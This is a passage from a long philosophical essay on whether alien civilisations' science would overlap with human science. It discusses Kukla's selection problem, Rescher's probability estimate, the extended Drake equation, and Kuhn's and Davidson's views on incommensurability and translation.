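| 10¹² | 1 | about 63% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.001 | about 0.1% |

Nobody knows N, or even how to count truths. The list "three is greater than two", "four is greater than two" and so on is infinite. Truths also come in bundles, because anyone who knows a law can work out many of its consequences. Suppose that N is 10⁹ but the truths come in a million bundles of 1,000, and each civilisation knows 1,000 whole bundles. The expected number of shared truths is still 1,000, but the chance of sharing none rises from practically zero to about 37 per cent. But two civilisations with one bundle in common would have 1,000 shared truths to discuss.

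The least realistic assumption is that scientists draw truths at random. If they drew from an enormous store, two of them would hardly ever find the same truth, yet scientists have often made the same discovery independently. The newsletter essay *Measure for Measure* discusses the inference that such discoveries must be in some sense inevitable. Newton and Leibniz both found the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both found natural selection. But the members of each pair had read many of the same books, and Darwin and Wallace both credited Malthus's essay on population. These cases are good evidence against random drawing, but they don't show how much of the agreement came from nature and how much from a shared education.

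A better model gives each truth its own chance of discovery. If humans find truth i with probability pᵢ and aliens independently find it with probability qᵢ, the expected overlap is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all truths. Suppose 1,000 truths are so simple or useful that each civilisation has an even chance of finding each one. These add 1,000 × ½ × ½ = 250 truths to the expected overlap, even if N is 10¹⁵ or larger.

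This supports the optimist's case only if the same truths are easy for both humans and aliens. If aliens find a different thousand truths easy, the chance that both sides find any given truth is again tiny. Minsky's search through small machines gives some reason to think that counting is easy for both.

### The rescues that Kukla rejects

Kukla considered several reasons to expect two advanced sciences to overlap. The first is that there may be trillions of truths about nature but only a few fundamental laws, so the two sciences should at least share those laws. He replied that there may be a huge number of fundamental laws, or none at all, only an endless series of deeper ones. Even if there are just a few, we have no reason to think that either we or the aliens have found them. Baker supports the possibility of endlessly deeper laws with a passage from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer,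 who observes that physicists have kept finding new levels, from elements to atoms to electrons and perhaps on to strings.

Schaffer and Weinberg are describing the same history, and they could both be right, because physics might keep merging its branches forever without reaching a final theory. The optimist could still be right without a bottom level, because two sciences might pass through some of the same levels on the way down, as ours passed through atoms.

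Baker sketches an argument from the range of modern physics, which deals with objects of every size, so we study things of whatever size the aliens study. In this argument, their science must also reflect some real structure in the world if they can use it to build technology. The weak point is that two things of the same size may have little else in common, and even a physicist and an ecologist studying the same pond may not share any results.

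Kukla replies to the appeal to mathematics that the selection problem arises there too. Two civilisations might each have mathematics but share none of it. Baker finds this extraordinary, because humans have already explored a great variety of formal systems, including inconsistent ones, and are good at telling patterns from noise. But that shows that we could probably learn alien mathematics, while Kukla was asking whether we would already know some of it. Minsky's search and Tennenbaum's theorem are more relevant. They don't prove that aliens do arithmetic, but they are the kind of positive evidence that Kukla said was missing.

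Another defence of a shared science appeals to common conditions of life. If evolution instils useful ideas in a species, and some conditions of survival are the same wherever intelligence evolves, then humans and aliens may start with some of the same true beliefs and build their sciences on them. Kukla doubted both assumptions but argued that the conclusion would not follow even if they were true. Baker agrees. Lions and capybaras live on the same planet but face very different problems, and science has repeatedly overturned beliefs that come naturally to us. For example, most people expect a moving object to stop when nothing pushes it, contrary to Newton's first law.

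Still, a shared mistake could be as useful as a shared truth for starting a conversation. Two peoples who both thought that moving objects naturally stop could talk at length about how carts move. Sagan's purpose was communication, so the optimist could rely on shared beliefs without first showing that they are true.

### Who builds a transmitter?

The most promising defence is that aliens who can send us a radio message must have radio technology, and so presumably some of the science behind it. Kukla answered that a species could evolve organs that send and receive radio waves without any knowledge or even intelligence, and that we have no reason to suppose that the Aldebaranians use radio anyway. He later generalised the point, saying that all we know about them is that they are intelligent, and that humans were intelligent for a very long time before they had any science. As long as the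 aliens may have no science at all, he argued, no one can show that X is improbable.

Baker replies that this changes the subject. Sagan was talking about a civilisation that can exchange messages between stars, so we know more about the aliens than just that they are intelligent. Simple radio organs might evolve, but transmitting between stars is much harder. Purcell's example used a one-megawatt transmitter with a bandwidth of one cycle per second and a 300-foot dish at each end.

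If, for example, only one intelligent species in a thousand developed anything like our physics, and no other species ever built an interstellar transmitter, a species picked at random would almost certainly share none of our physics, but every species whose signal we received would share some of it. Kukla is right about intelligent species in general, which may well include some that don't use radio, while Purcell and Sagan were talking about species whose signals we might receive.

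It is harder to say how much science a transmitter requires. In 1901 Guglielmo Marconi sent a radio signal across the Atlantic, although nobody could explain how the waves got round the curve of the Earth. The following year Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly suggested that they bounce off a layer high in the atmosphere. So engineers can get ahead of theory, but Marconi's equipment was developed from apparatus that Heinrich Hertz had built to test Maxwell's ideas, and it is hard to imagine anyone building a megawatt transmitter by trial and error. Baker's reply makes it likely that we would share some knowledge of electricity with any civilisation we heard from, but it gives no similar assurance about evolution, geology or quarks.

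### Do we need a shared science to talk?

Kukla's second objection is that the argument is superfluous. Babies learn a language within a few years, without unusual effort, from people they have never discussed anything with. If they don't need a shared topic to start from, he argued, we don't need a shared science to learn Aldebaranian.

Baker thinks this confuses two kinds of common ground. A baby has never had a conversation with its parents, so in that sense they have no topics in common. But it has the same kind of body, lives in the same house, can see what they point at, and may have an inborn capacity for human language, as Noam Chomsky proposed. Kukla's comparison would suit aliens who had landed and were willing to spend years with us, but not a radio message, where neither side can point at anything.

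Baker agrees that the argument is superfluous, but for a different reason. Objects on any planet move under the same mechanics and gravity, only some kinds of chemistry could support complex life, and any animal needs something like pain to make it withdraw from harm. Anyone who expects the two sciences to overlap must already believe in some shared conditions like these, and the two sides could talk about the conditions themselves. This helps most when they can meet, because a radio sender would still need some way to indicate these things. A message like the Cosmic Call could include a drawing of a falling object, but pain would be much harder to convey.

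### Planet Q

In 2016 Charles Day, an editor at *Physics Today*, invited readers to imagine extraterrestrial science. Keaton (2017), in *Science is indeed special*, replied with a letter about the cold, dark Planet Q, whose microscopic inhabitants can see single photons and feel single atoms. Nothing in their experience is smooth, and even time seems to lurch forward, because they notice it only through sudden, unpredictable changes. They have advanced nanotechnology and a science based on discrete mathematics and number theory. The Schrödinger equation would surprise them because it leaves out the quantum jump, which they consider the world's most prominent feature.

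Planet Q's inhabitants also have no use for electromagnetic waves, though their own equations include something like diffraction and interference. Keaton compares them to ants on a pointillist painting who hear that they are standing on a picture of an umbrella. The ants can see the dots but don't understand why anyone would group them. Light rays would seem stranger still to the inhabitants, since even human physicists agree that rays don't exist and use them only to simplify calculations. The inhabitants don't need this simplification because their brains work like quantum computers.

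The letter then turns to the Shadow people, who are made of dark matter and are as large as galaxies. Their physics describes dark matter and leaves out the details of electrons, protons and neutrons, which hardly affect them. This is close to Kukla's selection problem, with two true sciences covering different parts of one universe. The two would still overlap a little, because dark matter responds to gravity, and the Shadow people could presumably discuss that with us. Keaton draws no conclusion from this. He ends with a boy called Timmy, who has made the multiverse on a stove for a science fair and whose "Wow!" lasts 100 billion of our years.

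Planet Q goes further than Cairns's contingentists, who accept that Schrödinger's equation may be inevitable. Human physicists have already developed a science that partly resembles Planet Q's. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg developed a quantum mechanics based on jumps between separate energy levels. He used tables of numbers where Schrödinger would soon use a smooth wave. The two theories looked so different that many physicists took them for rivals, but in 1926 Schrödinger showed that they were equivalent. Heisenberg's version still used continuous time, so it isn't quite Planet Q's physics, but it suggests that a science of jumps could imply, in Hacking's sense, much of what ours does.

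If Planet Q's inhabitants wanted to contact us, they would also have a practical reason to adopt the concept of an electromagnetic field. A megawatt transmitter tuned to the hydrogen line, like the one in Purcell's example, emits about 10³⁰ photons per second. Even an engineer who could see each photon would have to use averages to design the dish, and Maxwell's equations are a very efficient way to work with them.

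## Why did Rescher expect alien science to differ from ours?

In *The Realm of Facts*, Rescher (2020) holds that aliens have a science if they have its functional equivalent, an activity that aims to explain, predict and control nature, whatever theories it produces. An alien physics would therefore count as science even if a human physicist recognised little of it. Any estimate of how common alien science is depends on whether such cases are included.

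He chose this test because comparing theories would disqualify our own predecessors. The speculations of the earliest Greek philosophers look very little like modern science, and he adds that today's physics isn't much like Newton's either. Because the test is generous, he can hold that aliens on millions of planets may do science, but that hardly any of them do science we would find familiar.

### Two parties to every science

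Rescher thinks of science as a kind of chemistry in which nature supplies one ingredient and the inquirers supply the other. He accepts that nature's laws seem to be the same everywhere, but different inquirers can still produce different science, just as sodium makes table salt when it reacts with chlorine and caustic soda when it reacts with water. He doubts that anyone could separate nature's contribution from the inquirers' afterwards.

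The inquirers contribute their senses, their culture's idea of what is interesting, and a practical need to know some things more than others. Rescher's everyday example is a piece of driftwood, which a botanist, a chemist, a painter and a woodcarver would describe differently. His historical example is the Sun, which early peoples regarded as a god, some ancient thinkers as a mass of fire, and we as a thermonuclear reactor.

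The botanist and the woodcarver can both be right about the driftwood, and they could combine their notes. This example suggests that two sciences could differ forever without either being wrong. The descriptions of the Sun conflict, and astronomers have good evidence that it isn't a fire, because a Sun that burned like coal would have gone out within several thousand years. That example shows only that sciences differ when they are at different stages.

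### Formulation, topics and concepts

Rescher expects alien sciences to differ from ours in their mathematics, their topics and their concepts. As an example of different mathematics, he imagines jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, much as Atiyah did. They might have an "anumerical" arithmetic, with which they could compare amounts but not count them. Their geometry might be mostly topology, which deals with features such as holes and knots that survive stretching. Other aliens might, like the ancient Greeks, have Euclid's geometry but no calculus. Aliens' mathematical descriptions of nature could therefore be very different from ours without being truer or falser.

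Differences of this kind may be fairly superficial. Field's version of Newtonian gravity uses only comparisons, yet it describes the same motions as the usual version. Newton presented much of the *Principia* as geometry, and later mathematicians rewrote it using calculus without changing the physics.

The choice of topics, which Rescher calls a science's orientation, could vary much more. A society of porpoises might know a lot about moving water and nothing about crystals, while mole-like creatures might never think of optics. Aliens who communicated by smell might theorise about how thoughts travel through the air. On a planet without lodestones or thunderstorms, the inhabitants might never have reason to think about electromagnetism. Some aliens might put all their effort into studying societies and trade.

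Human astronomy also has local causes. People live on the surface of a planet, have eyes that can see the stars, and depend on crops whose seasons match the positions of the heavenly bodies. Freitas suggests that if Newton had started from geology, he might have found the laws of heat and diffusion before those of motion and gravity. But Freitas also warns against "astronomical chauvinism", the belief that astronomy is the only way into basic science, because he thinks any natural science could start the process. The choice of a first topic then matters less, provided that one topic leads to others.

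The deepest difference would be in concepts. Rescher compares the medicine of Galen, the Greek physician who explained illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids, with that of Pasteur, who explained much of it by microbes. Each theory has a central idea that does not fit into the other. Similarly, aliens who lived as overlapping parts of one diffuse mass might describe all of nature in social terms, based on a kind of shared experience that humans have never had.

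He also compares alien science with our science in the far future. We can't even predict the questions future scientists will ask, because those questions will depend on answers nobody has yet. He infers that an alien science would look like gibberish to us unless the aliens taught it to us from the beginning.

The medical example is weak support for the claim that Galen's and Pasteur's theories had no common subject. Their concepts differed, but both men were trying to explain why people get fevers and what might cure them, and a doctor can compare their treatments by counting how many patients recover. Two theories can therefore have different concepts and still be tested against the same facts, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's were. Showing that two theories had no common subject would require a case in which no such comparison was possible.

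### Do aliens have the same problem to solve?

Rescher considers a tempting argument against his view, that common problems force common solutions. Humans and aliens both have to cope with the same world, and natural science is our way of doing so, so it is probably theirs too.

Rescher rejects the claim that aliens and humans face the same problem. Aliens live in different surroundings, with different bodies and needs, so coping with the world is a different task for them. An argument that assumes they share our problem therefore assumes what it was supposed to prove. He accepts that nature is uniform, but this means only that exactly the same question has the same answer everywhere. Aliens may ask different questions, or ask them in a different order, and later questions depend on earlier answers.

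Freitas quotes an example from Sagan that shows how easily two different questions can seem the same. Mercury rotates three times for every two orbits of the Sun, and its orbit is far from circular. At one place on its equator, the Sun would rise small, grow as it climbed, stop just past its highest point, move backwards, and then resume its course and shrink. A quarter of the way round the planet, an enormous Sun would rise, stop, set again and then rise properly. Astronomers at the two places would answer "What does the Sun do?" very differently, because each would be asking about the Sun's motion as seen from their own location.

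The example also suggests how such astronomers could come to agree. Mercury's spin and orbit explain what both of them see in the sky, so once they compared observations, each would have a reason to look for a theory that covered both. Sagan imagines them meeting with scornful disbelief, but that reaction would come from their attitudes more than from anything about Mercury.

Rescher's reply therefore works against anyone who simply assumes that humans and aliens share a problem. But he also assumes something when he says we must presume that the aliens' situation is substantially different. It may differ from ours in only some respects. For example, porpoises and people have little use for each other's food or shelter, but both need to know where a moving object will be a second later.

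### Could one science be ahead of another?

Rescher came to this topic by asking whether an alien civilisation might be scientifically more advanced than ours. He argues that one science can be ahead of another only if both are developing in the same direction. A concert pianist is more advanced than a beginner, but Chinese cookery is neither more nor less advanced than Roman cookery. He compares science to a rail network with many distant destinations, where a civilisation on another line is neither ahead of us nor behind us.

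Rescher thought that impressive technology wouldn't show that aliens were ahead of us in science, because bees do things that we can't. Victory in a war wouldn't show it either, since the Mongols overran civilisations that were not inferior to their own. The aliens' success would have to come from a better understanding of the things that our science is about.

But Rescher's own definition seems to allow more ranking than this. If a science is whatever explains, predicts and controls nature, then two sciences have the same purposes even when they share no concepts, and one may serve those purposes better. If aliens could reliably predict our weather three months ahead, we would reasonably call them more advanced in meteorology, even if we couldn't follow their theory. Rescher anticipates part of this objection and says that successful predictions might come from natural attunement instead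 of understanding. That could be true of a single skill, like a bird's navigation, but it becomes less believable as the range of successful predictions grows. His argument works better where the topics don't overlap, since nobody can say whether a good theory of eddies is ahead of a good theory of crystals.

### An estimate of about one

Astronomers often argue that with so many planets, some civilisation must have got further than we have. Rescher responds with his own estimate. He published his argument several times, including in Regis's 1985 collection and in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*. The figures below are from the 2020 version. He took most of the astronomical ones from Sagan and from Stephen Dole, author of a book on habitable planets.

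| Condition | Factor | Number left in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Star systems (10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ each) | | 10²² |
| Habitable planets | 0.1 × 0.1 | 10²⁰ |
| Life, then complex animals, then intelligent and sociable ones | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10¹⁴ |
| A technology that passes from one generation to the next | 0.01 | 10¹² |
| Large, organised societies | 0.1 | 10¹¹ |
| Institutions that collect and preserve knowledge | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ |
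| A technology that keeps developing | 0.01 | 10⁸ |
| A theoretical study of nature | 0.1 | 10⁷ |
| A science that guides technology | 0.001 | 10⁴ |
| Questions close enough to ours for a comparison | 0.0001 | 1 |

So about ten million civilisations have some kind of science, or one for every ten thousand galaxies. About one has a science like ours, and our own civilisation already counts as one. Rescher concludes that it isn't far-fetched to think we might be alone in having such a science, even in a universe with plenty of other intelligent life.

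He is careful to say "might", and the arithmetic supports his caution. If each planet has its own independent chance of having such a civilisation and the expected total is one, the expected number on planets other than Earth is still about one. The chance that at least one exists besides ours is about 63 per cent, and it would almost certainly be in another galaxy.

The result is very sensitive to the last seven factors, which concern societies and their interests. If each were ten times larger, the final figure would be ten million instead of one. That would turn three of them, which started at 0.1, into certainties. Raising only the other four tenfold would still give ten thousand. If all seven were ten times smaller, the figure would be one in ten million.

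Rescher admits that his numbers deserve little credence and that he is on "very thin ice" with the social ones. He still finds their general tendency instructive, because a long series of modest probabilities multiplies to something tiny. In his example, twelve turning points with a one-in-a-hundred chance each have a combined probability of 10⁻²⁴, so the expected number of successes among 10²² star systems is 0.01. If each chance were one in ten, however, the expected number would be ten billion, so a long series of conditions doesn't show that success is rare without an estimate of how likely each condition is.

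In *Beyond Experience*, the philosopher Swartz (2001) is sceptical of all such calculations because they rest on so many tenuous assumptions. But he agrees with Rescher that nothing about science is inevitable, and he thinks Newtonian physics was no more bound to appear than Beethoven's music. He points to peoples who lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or the wheel, and thinks they might have gone on like that for ever.

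Both philosophers rely here on the histories of particular societies, but the estimate is about planets, and a planet has a science if any one of its societies ever develops one. Suppose a planet has 1,000 societies over its history, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of developing a progressive technology. The chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99 per cent. Real societies are not independent, and if a whole species lacks curiosity, all its societies may fail for that reason. Still, Rescher supports his low figure for complex societies by saying that Stone Age people never formed them, although their descendants did.

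Societies also borrow from each other, as Whiteson and Warner stress. They trace modern science to several traditions, including the astronomy that ancient Indus Valley rituals required and the optics of Ibn al-Haytham, who explained how he reached his conclusions. If they are right, other societies contributed to the scientific revolution rather than separately failing to produce one. Different societies can also arrive at the same invention. Swartz calls place-value numerals an invention of genius that took thousands of years to emerge, but the Maya developed them independently, with a sign for zero.

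There is a more specific problem with the factor of 0.001, which is Rescher's estimate of the chance that a civilisation with a theoretical science and a progressive technology will connect the two. He cites the ancient Greeks, the Chinese and the Byzantines as peoples who failed to make the connection, but he had already excluded the Greeks and the Chinese two steps earlier for lacking a progressive technology. By his own account, only European civilisation reached this step, and it succeeded. One success in one attempt isn't much evidence, but it gives no support to odds of a thousand to one against. Without this factor, the final figure is 1,000.

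Rescher sets the factor for similar questions as low as 0.0001 because he has already concluded that sciences can develop in very many directions. Someone who expects most of those directions to converge would choose a much larger number. The estimate therefore follows from his view and can't serve as independent evidence for it.

### What instruments change

In 1932 Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was looking for the source of the static on transatlantic radio calls. He found that part of it came from the Milky Way. Thirty years later, a rocket carried X-ray detectors above the atmosphere, which blocks X-rays, and they picked up a powerful source in the constellation Scorpius. Human beings can't sense either kind of radiation from space, yet radio and X-ray astronomy are now ordinary parts of human science.

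Rescher describes our science as that of a creature that gets its most important information by sight, and he suggests that aliens might signal with gravity waves instead of radio. Instruments are a serious difficulty for this argument from the senses, because they turn something their users can't perceive into something they can, such as a line on a screen. Humans can't sense gravity waves, but physicists have been detecting them since 2015. A blind species could similarly detect light with a meter that clicked.

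The moles might even develop optics. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel discovered infrared radiation when he spread sunlight with a prism and put thermometers in the colours. The thermometer he placed just beyond the red end, where he could see nothing, warmed up the most. A mole that came to the surface could also detect sunlight without seeing it, because it would feel the Sun's warmth on one side of its body. It could then discover that the warmth travels in straight lines, bounces off polished metal and bends when it passes through glass.

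Rescher could reply that he says only that aliens must use their natural senses "to begin with", which does not rule out instruments later. He also argues that different interests lead to different technologies, and different technologies to different sciences. On this view, instruments extend a science in the direction it was already going. Jansky's discovery fits this view quite well, since he built his antenna to help his employer provide clearer telephone calls. Astronomers paid little attention to the discovery for years, and an amateur, Grote Reber, continued the work with a dish he built in his back yard.

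But Jansky's employer had no interest in the Milky Way. The static came from there anyway, and an engineer who wanted to get rid of it had to find that out. Instruments often respond to things their builders weren't looking for, so the topics a species studies depend partly on nature and not only on its interests. A species with good instruments is therefore unlikely to stay within the limits of its senses forever. Such accidental discoveries are much weaker evidence about which of the many possible topics the species would reach, or how soon.

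### Different topics and common laws

A porpoise's theory of eddies doesn't contradict a human theory of crystals. McGinn says in *Earth Philosophy* that the content of a science may depend on the planet where it develops, and that this doesn't imply relativism about truth. A species on an entirely liquid or gaseous world might have a science that only partly overlapped with ours. In McGinn's example, humans would know only Earth chemistry, but that chemistry would presumably work there too if the same chemicals were present.

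Rescher can accept all this, because he never said that the aliens would be wrong. He even gives the reason for it in his principle that the same question gets the same answer. A porpoise that studied crystals would find that table salt forms cubes. His examples of different topics therefore show that two sciences may not overlap at a given time. They don't show that either side would reject the other's results, and they leave open whether the two would overlap later.

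Many physicists believe that mature sciences would converge. When the mathematician Hamming (1998) asked physicist friends at Los Alamos, they all agreed that aliens would have essentially the same mathematics as us. They argued that the aliens must have some equivalent of Maxwell's equations, which more or less imply our calculus. Hamming thought the word "essentially" needed some explanation, because physicists themselves have three different ways to formulate quantum mechanics.

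The inference from the equations to the calculus is weaker in reverse. Swartz observes that Leibniz invented the calculus independently of Newton but was not on the way to Newton's mechanics, with its universal gravitation and equal and opposite reactions. So the physicists' argument depends on its first step, that aliens would have studied electricity and magnetism thoroughly enough to need such equations.

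That step is fairly safe for aliens who send us a radio signal, as Baker argued against Kukla. Rescher says a science like ours would need a close concern with the mathematical laws of the electromagnetic spectrum, and the builders of a transmitter would very probably share that concern. So his estimate may be much too low for the species we could hear from, which were the ones Purcell, his main target, had in mind.

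Even if human and alien science arrived at the same fundamental laws, they might have little else in common. Whiteson told The Planetary Society that he finds it unsettling how well science works without knowledge of the smallest things. Physicists can describe flowing water with equations that ignore what water is made of, and nobody uses particle physics to predict hurricanes. He compares scientific knowledge to a quilt whose squares were sewn separately, each because somebody was fascinated by it. Aliens might have the square for particle physics and none of the others. He exaggerates a little when he says that we can't derive the equations of fluids from the motion of particles, since physicists can do so for thin gases. But in practice a species could know our fundamental laws and still lack most of our other science.

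### The extended Drake equation

Whiteson and Warner's equation covers some of the same questions in fewer steps. The Planetary Society's *The Extended Drake Equation* defines the equation's factors, some of which match parts of the 2020 estimate.

| Factor | What it counts | Nearest part of the 2020 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| N(aliens) | Civilisations able to communicate | Everything down to a technology that keeps developing |
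| f(science) | Those that practise experimental science | A theoretical study of nature (0.1), and perhaps a science that guides technology (0.001) |
| f(communication) | Those with which we could reach mutual understanding | None |
| f(questions) | Those that ask scientific questions like ours | Questions close enough for a comparison (0.0001) |
| f(answers) | Those whose answers resemble ours | None |

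Drake's original equation covers only our own galaxy. Rescher's figures leave 10⁸ civilisations with a developing technology in 10¹¹ galaxies, so his N for the Milky Way would be about a thousandth of a civilisation. He reports that Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii expected between ten thousand and a million scientifically sophisticated civilisations in our galaxy alone. They disagree with Rescher mostly about how often anyone does science at all. His figure for that is about a billion times lower than theirs, while his two factors for resemblance to our science reduce it by a further factor of ten million.

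Rescher also sets the limits of science differently from Whiteson and Warner. For Whiteson and Warner, f(science) ultimately depends on whether the wish to understand nature is common among intelligent beings or unique to humans. They note that for most of history, craftsmen experimented without good theories and philosophers rarely tested theirs. Aristotle's physics lasted for well over a thousand years, although anyone can learn something about falling bodies by dropping a stone in a moving boat. By Rescher's definition, Aristotle was doing science because he tried to explain nature. But Rescher's estimate excludes the Greeks because they lacked a progressive technology, so his ten million civilisations must meet a stricter standard than his definition of science.

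Rescher left communication out of his estimate because he was asking whether a similar science exists, not whether we could find out about it. Johnston illustrates the difficulty of communication with the Danish and Norwegian word *hygge*, which is hard to translate into English even though English speakers like the concept. Aliens might use smells or subatomic particles instead of words.

On f(questions), Whiteson gives more weight to the order of discovery. He told The Planetary Society that people could easily have found radioactivity a hundred years earlier. Quantum ideas might then have come before Einstein, who might have produced a quantum theory of gravity from the start. Physicists have tried for about a century to combine quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, without success. Warner compares this history to a river whose streams separate and rejoin, whereas Rescher compares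 it to railway lines that end far apart. Much of the disagreement about alien science is about which comparison is more accurate. The mergers that Weinberg described support Warner's, but Rescher's could still be right because gravity and quantum theory remain separate.

The clearest difference is in the last fraction, f(answers). If the same question always has the same answer in nature, f(answers) should be 1 for any aliens who ask exactly what we ask. This is true of measurements, since two species that measure the wavelength of the hydrogen line will agree once they convert their units. It is less clearly true of theories, as Bohm's version of quantum mechanics shows, and Rescher himself holds that the data never determine a single theory. Whiteson also suspects that a species' senses influence which explanations it will accept. His fraction for answers allows for disagreement that could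 remain even after two species came to ask the same questions.

Multiplying the fractions can also mislead. Suppose that half of all communicating civilisations are like us in all four respects and the other half in none. Each fraction taken separately is one half, so their product is one sixteenth, but the true share is one half. The product is correct only if each fraction counts civilisations that have already met the earlier conditions, which makes the last three fractions 1. Real aliens would probably fall between this case and one in which the four respects are unrelated, because those who do experiments and ask our questions should be easier to talk to than those who don't. Rescher words most of his steps in this conditional way, so his product is sound in form. His later factors should therefore describe civilisations that are already much like ours, yet he gives those factors the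 lowest values.

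## Could we learn a science built on different concepts?

Rescher's comparison of Galen with Pasteur suggested that two sciences might share a topic and still have central ideas that don't fit into each other. Kuhn found such cases throughout the history of human science. In 1962 he used "incommensurability" for several things, including differences in scientists' standards and in what they saw. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey 1993) traces how he gradually narrowed the term to a claim about translation. In the later version, most words that two theories share keep their meanings, and translation fails only for a small cluster of interdependent terms. According to the *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's unfinished last book, he came to regard incommensurability as "ubiquitous but local" and to see it between cultures and languages as well as theories.

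### Kinds that cut across each other

Kuhn's later account is mainly about words for kinds, such as "dog", "metal" and "planet". Under what he called the no-overlap principle, two kinds can't share members unless one contains the other. Every dog is a mammal, for example, but no dog is a cat. McDonough (2003) describes the principle as governing a theory's whole system of classification. People use kinds to predict how things will behave, so an animal that was both a dog and a cat would give them conflicting expectations. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn mentions an animal that lays eggs but suckles its young. Zoologists could count it as a mammal only by changing what it meant to be a mammal.

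His main chemical example in that essay is water. In 1750 chemists still sorted substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gas. They considered water an element, and being liquid was part of what made it water. From the 1780s, chemists allowed a single substance to exist in all three states. The modern kind H₂O only partly overlaps the old kind "liquid", because ice is H₂O but isn't liquid, while alcohol is liquid but isn't H₂O. To add H₂O to his list of kinds, a chemist of 1750 would therefore have had to stop treating solid, liquid and gas as the basic divisions of chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought that some statements make sense only after a new theory has introduced the words for them.

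Kuhn granted that we can still identify what those chemists called water, which was liquid H₂O. But the phrase "liquid H₂O" doesn't explain why they treated it as a basic kind. If aliens classified substances the same way, we could identify what they called water, but we would have more trouble understanding their chemistry textbooks.

### Phlogiston and oxygen

Many eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought burning bodies gave off. In their theory, a candle in a closed jar went out because the air could absorb no more phlogiston. A metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earthy powder called its calx, and heating the metal in air drove off the phlogiston and left the calx behind.

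In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He called it dephlogisticated air because it seemed able to absorb a lot of phlogiston. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier called the gas oxygen and reversed the explanation. He held that the metal was the simple substance and the calx was the metal combined with oxygen from the air.

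Some sentences of the older chemistry are easy to translate, while others have no modern equivalent.

| Phlogiston chemistry | Modern chemistry | Does it translate? |
|---|---|---|
| A candle goes out in a closed jar. | The same sentence | Yes |
| The calx of mercury weighs more than the mercury it came from. | Mercury oxide weighs more than the mercury it came from. | Yes |
| A candle burns better in dephlogisticated air than in common air. | A candle burns better in oxygen than in ordinary air. | The gas is the same, but the meaning of its name is lost |
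| Charcoal is richer in phlogiston than lead. | Charcoal combines with oxygen more readily than lead does. | The comparison survives, but the explanation doesn't |
| Metals are alike because they all contain the same principle, phlogiston. | None | No |

In the last sentence, a "principle" is an ingredient that gives its own qualities to every body that contains it, a notion modern chemistry lacks. Kuhn (1983) wrote in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that when meanings change in this way, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Sankey reports that Kuhn thought "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" were among the terms with no equivalent, and that a student had to learn them together before using any of them.

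The philosopher Philip Kitcher had suggested translating case by case. Where Priestley describes the gas in his jar, the translator writes "oxygen". Where he compares charcoal with lead, the translator writes about their attraction to oxygen, and elsewhere adds a note that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Kuhn replied that this would hide the theory. Chemists used one word because they thought one substance explained fire, stale air and the shine of metals, but a reader of Kitcher's version would find unconnected remarks.

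Even so, the two sides could test their theories against each other. Both could weigh a metal, heat it in air and find that it had gained weight. This was a problem for phlogiston chemists, who thought the metal had lost an ingredient, and a few of them answered that phlogiston must have negative weight. According to Sankey (1991), *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, this kind of comparison depends on what the theories' terms refer to. Two theories can conflict about the same sample even if no word for it has the same meaning in both. Aliens whose chemistry we couldn't translate might therefore convince us that ours was wrong.

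### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

In Kuhn's examples, most of the vocabulary still translates. An alien science might be untranslatable from beginning to end. In 1974 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, that this idea makes no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beings have a conceptual scheme different from ours only if we can't translate their language into ours.
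2. To call their noises or marks a language, we need some reason to think that they say things with them.
3. We get such a reason by matching what they utter to their circumstances and working out what they mean, which is the beginning of a translation.
4. So any evidence that translation is impossible is also evidence that they aren't speaking a language.

One might object that an alien theory could be true even if no one could translate it. Davidson replied that we have no grasp of truth apart from translation. He relied on Tarski, who held that a definition of truth for a language must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Without a translation, we couldn't say what would make an alien sentence true. This limits what we could say about the theory, but it doesn't show that the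 theory is untrue.

Davidson also imagined that we could translate the language of Saturn, and that Saturnians could translate the language of Pluto, but that we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. If a Saturnian told us that Plutonians had concepts beyond our reach, Davidson argued, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. That is a fair concern, but if the Saturnian had been reliable about everything we could check, it would be odd to doubt only this claim.

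Davidson's treatment of partial failure is closer to Kuhn's examples. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged that mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We decide between these explanations by assuming that he is right about most other things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson concluded that no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Similarly, one could say that Priestley had an unfamiliar concept of air, or that he had our concept and some false beliefs about it.

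### Rescher's defence of conceptual schemes

Rescher replied that we don't need a translation to recognise a language. We can tell that beings have one from how they use it, for instance to warn, instruct or bargain with each other. We can then interpret it by paraphrase and commentary, even where no sentence of ours will do as a translation. He also argued that the difference between conceptual schemes lies in the questions they allow, so one side often has no view at all on what the other asserts. Julius Caesar, for example, had no opinion on whether his sword contained tungsten, and couldn't even have wondered about it, because nobody in Rome had the concept of tungsten.

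I would be natural to look for a test case among undeciphered human languages, but they favour neither side decisively.

 

The Etruscans of ancient Italy clearly wrote in a language, though scholars can translate only part of what they left. But the Etruscans were human, and Davidson could say that whatever persuades us that they had a language also persuades us that a translation exists. With aliens we would have to rely more on what they did. This is harder for Rescher, because he argued that successful behaviour, like that of bees, might come from natural attunement instead of understanding. Still, if alien builders consulted the same marks every time they made the same machine, we would have good reason to call the marks writing before we could read any of them.

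### Translating and learning

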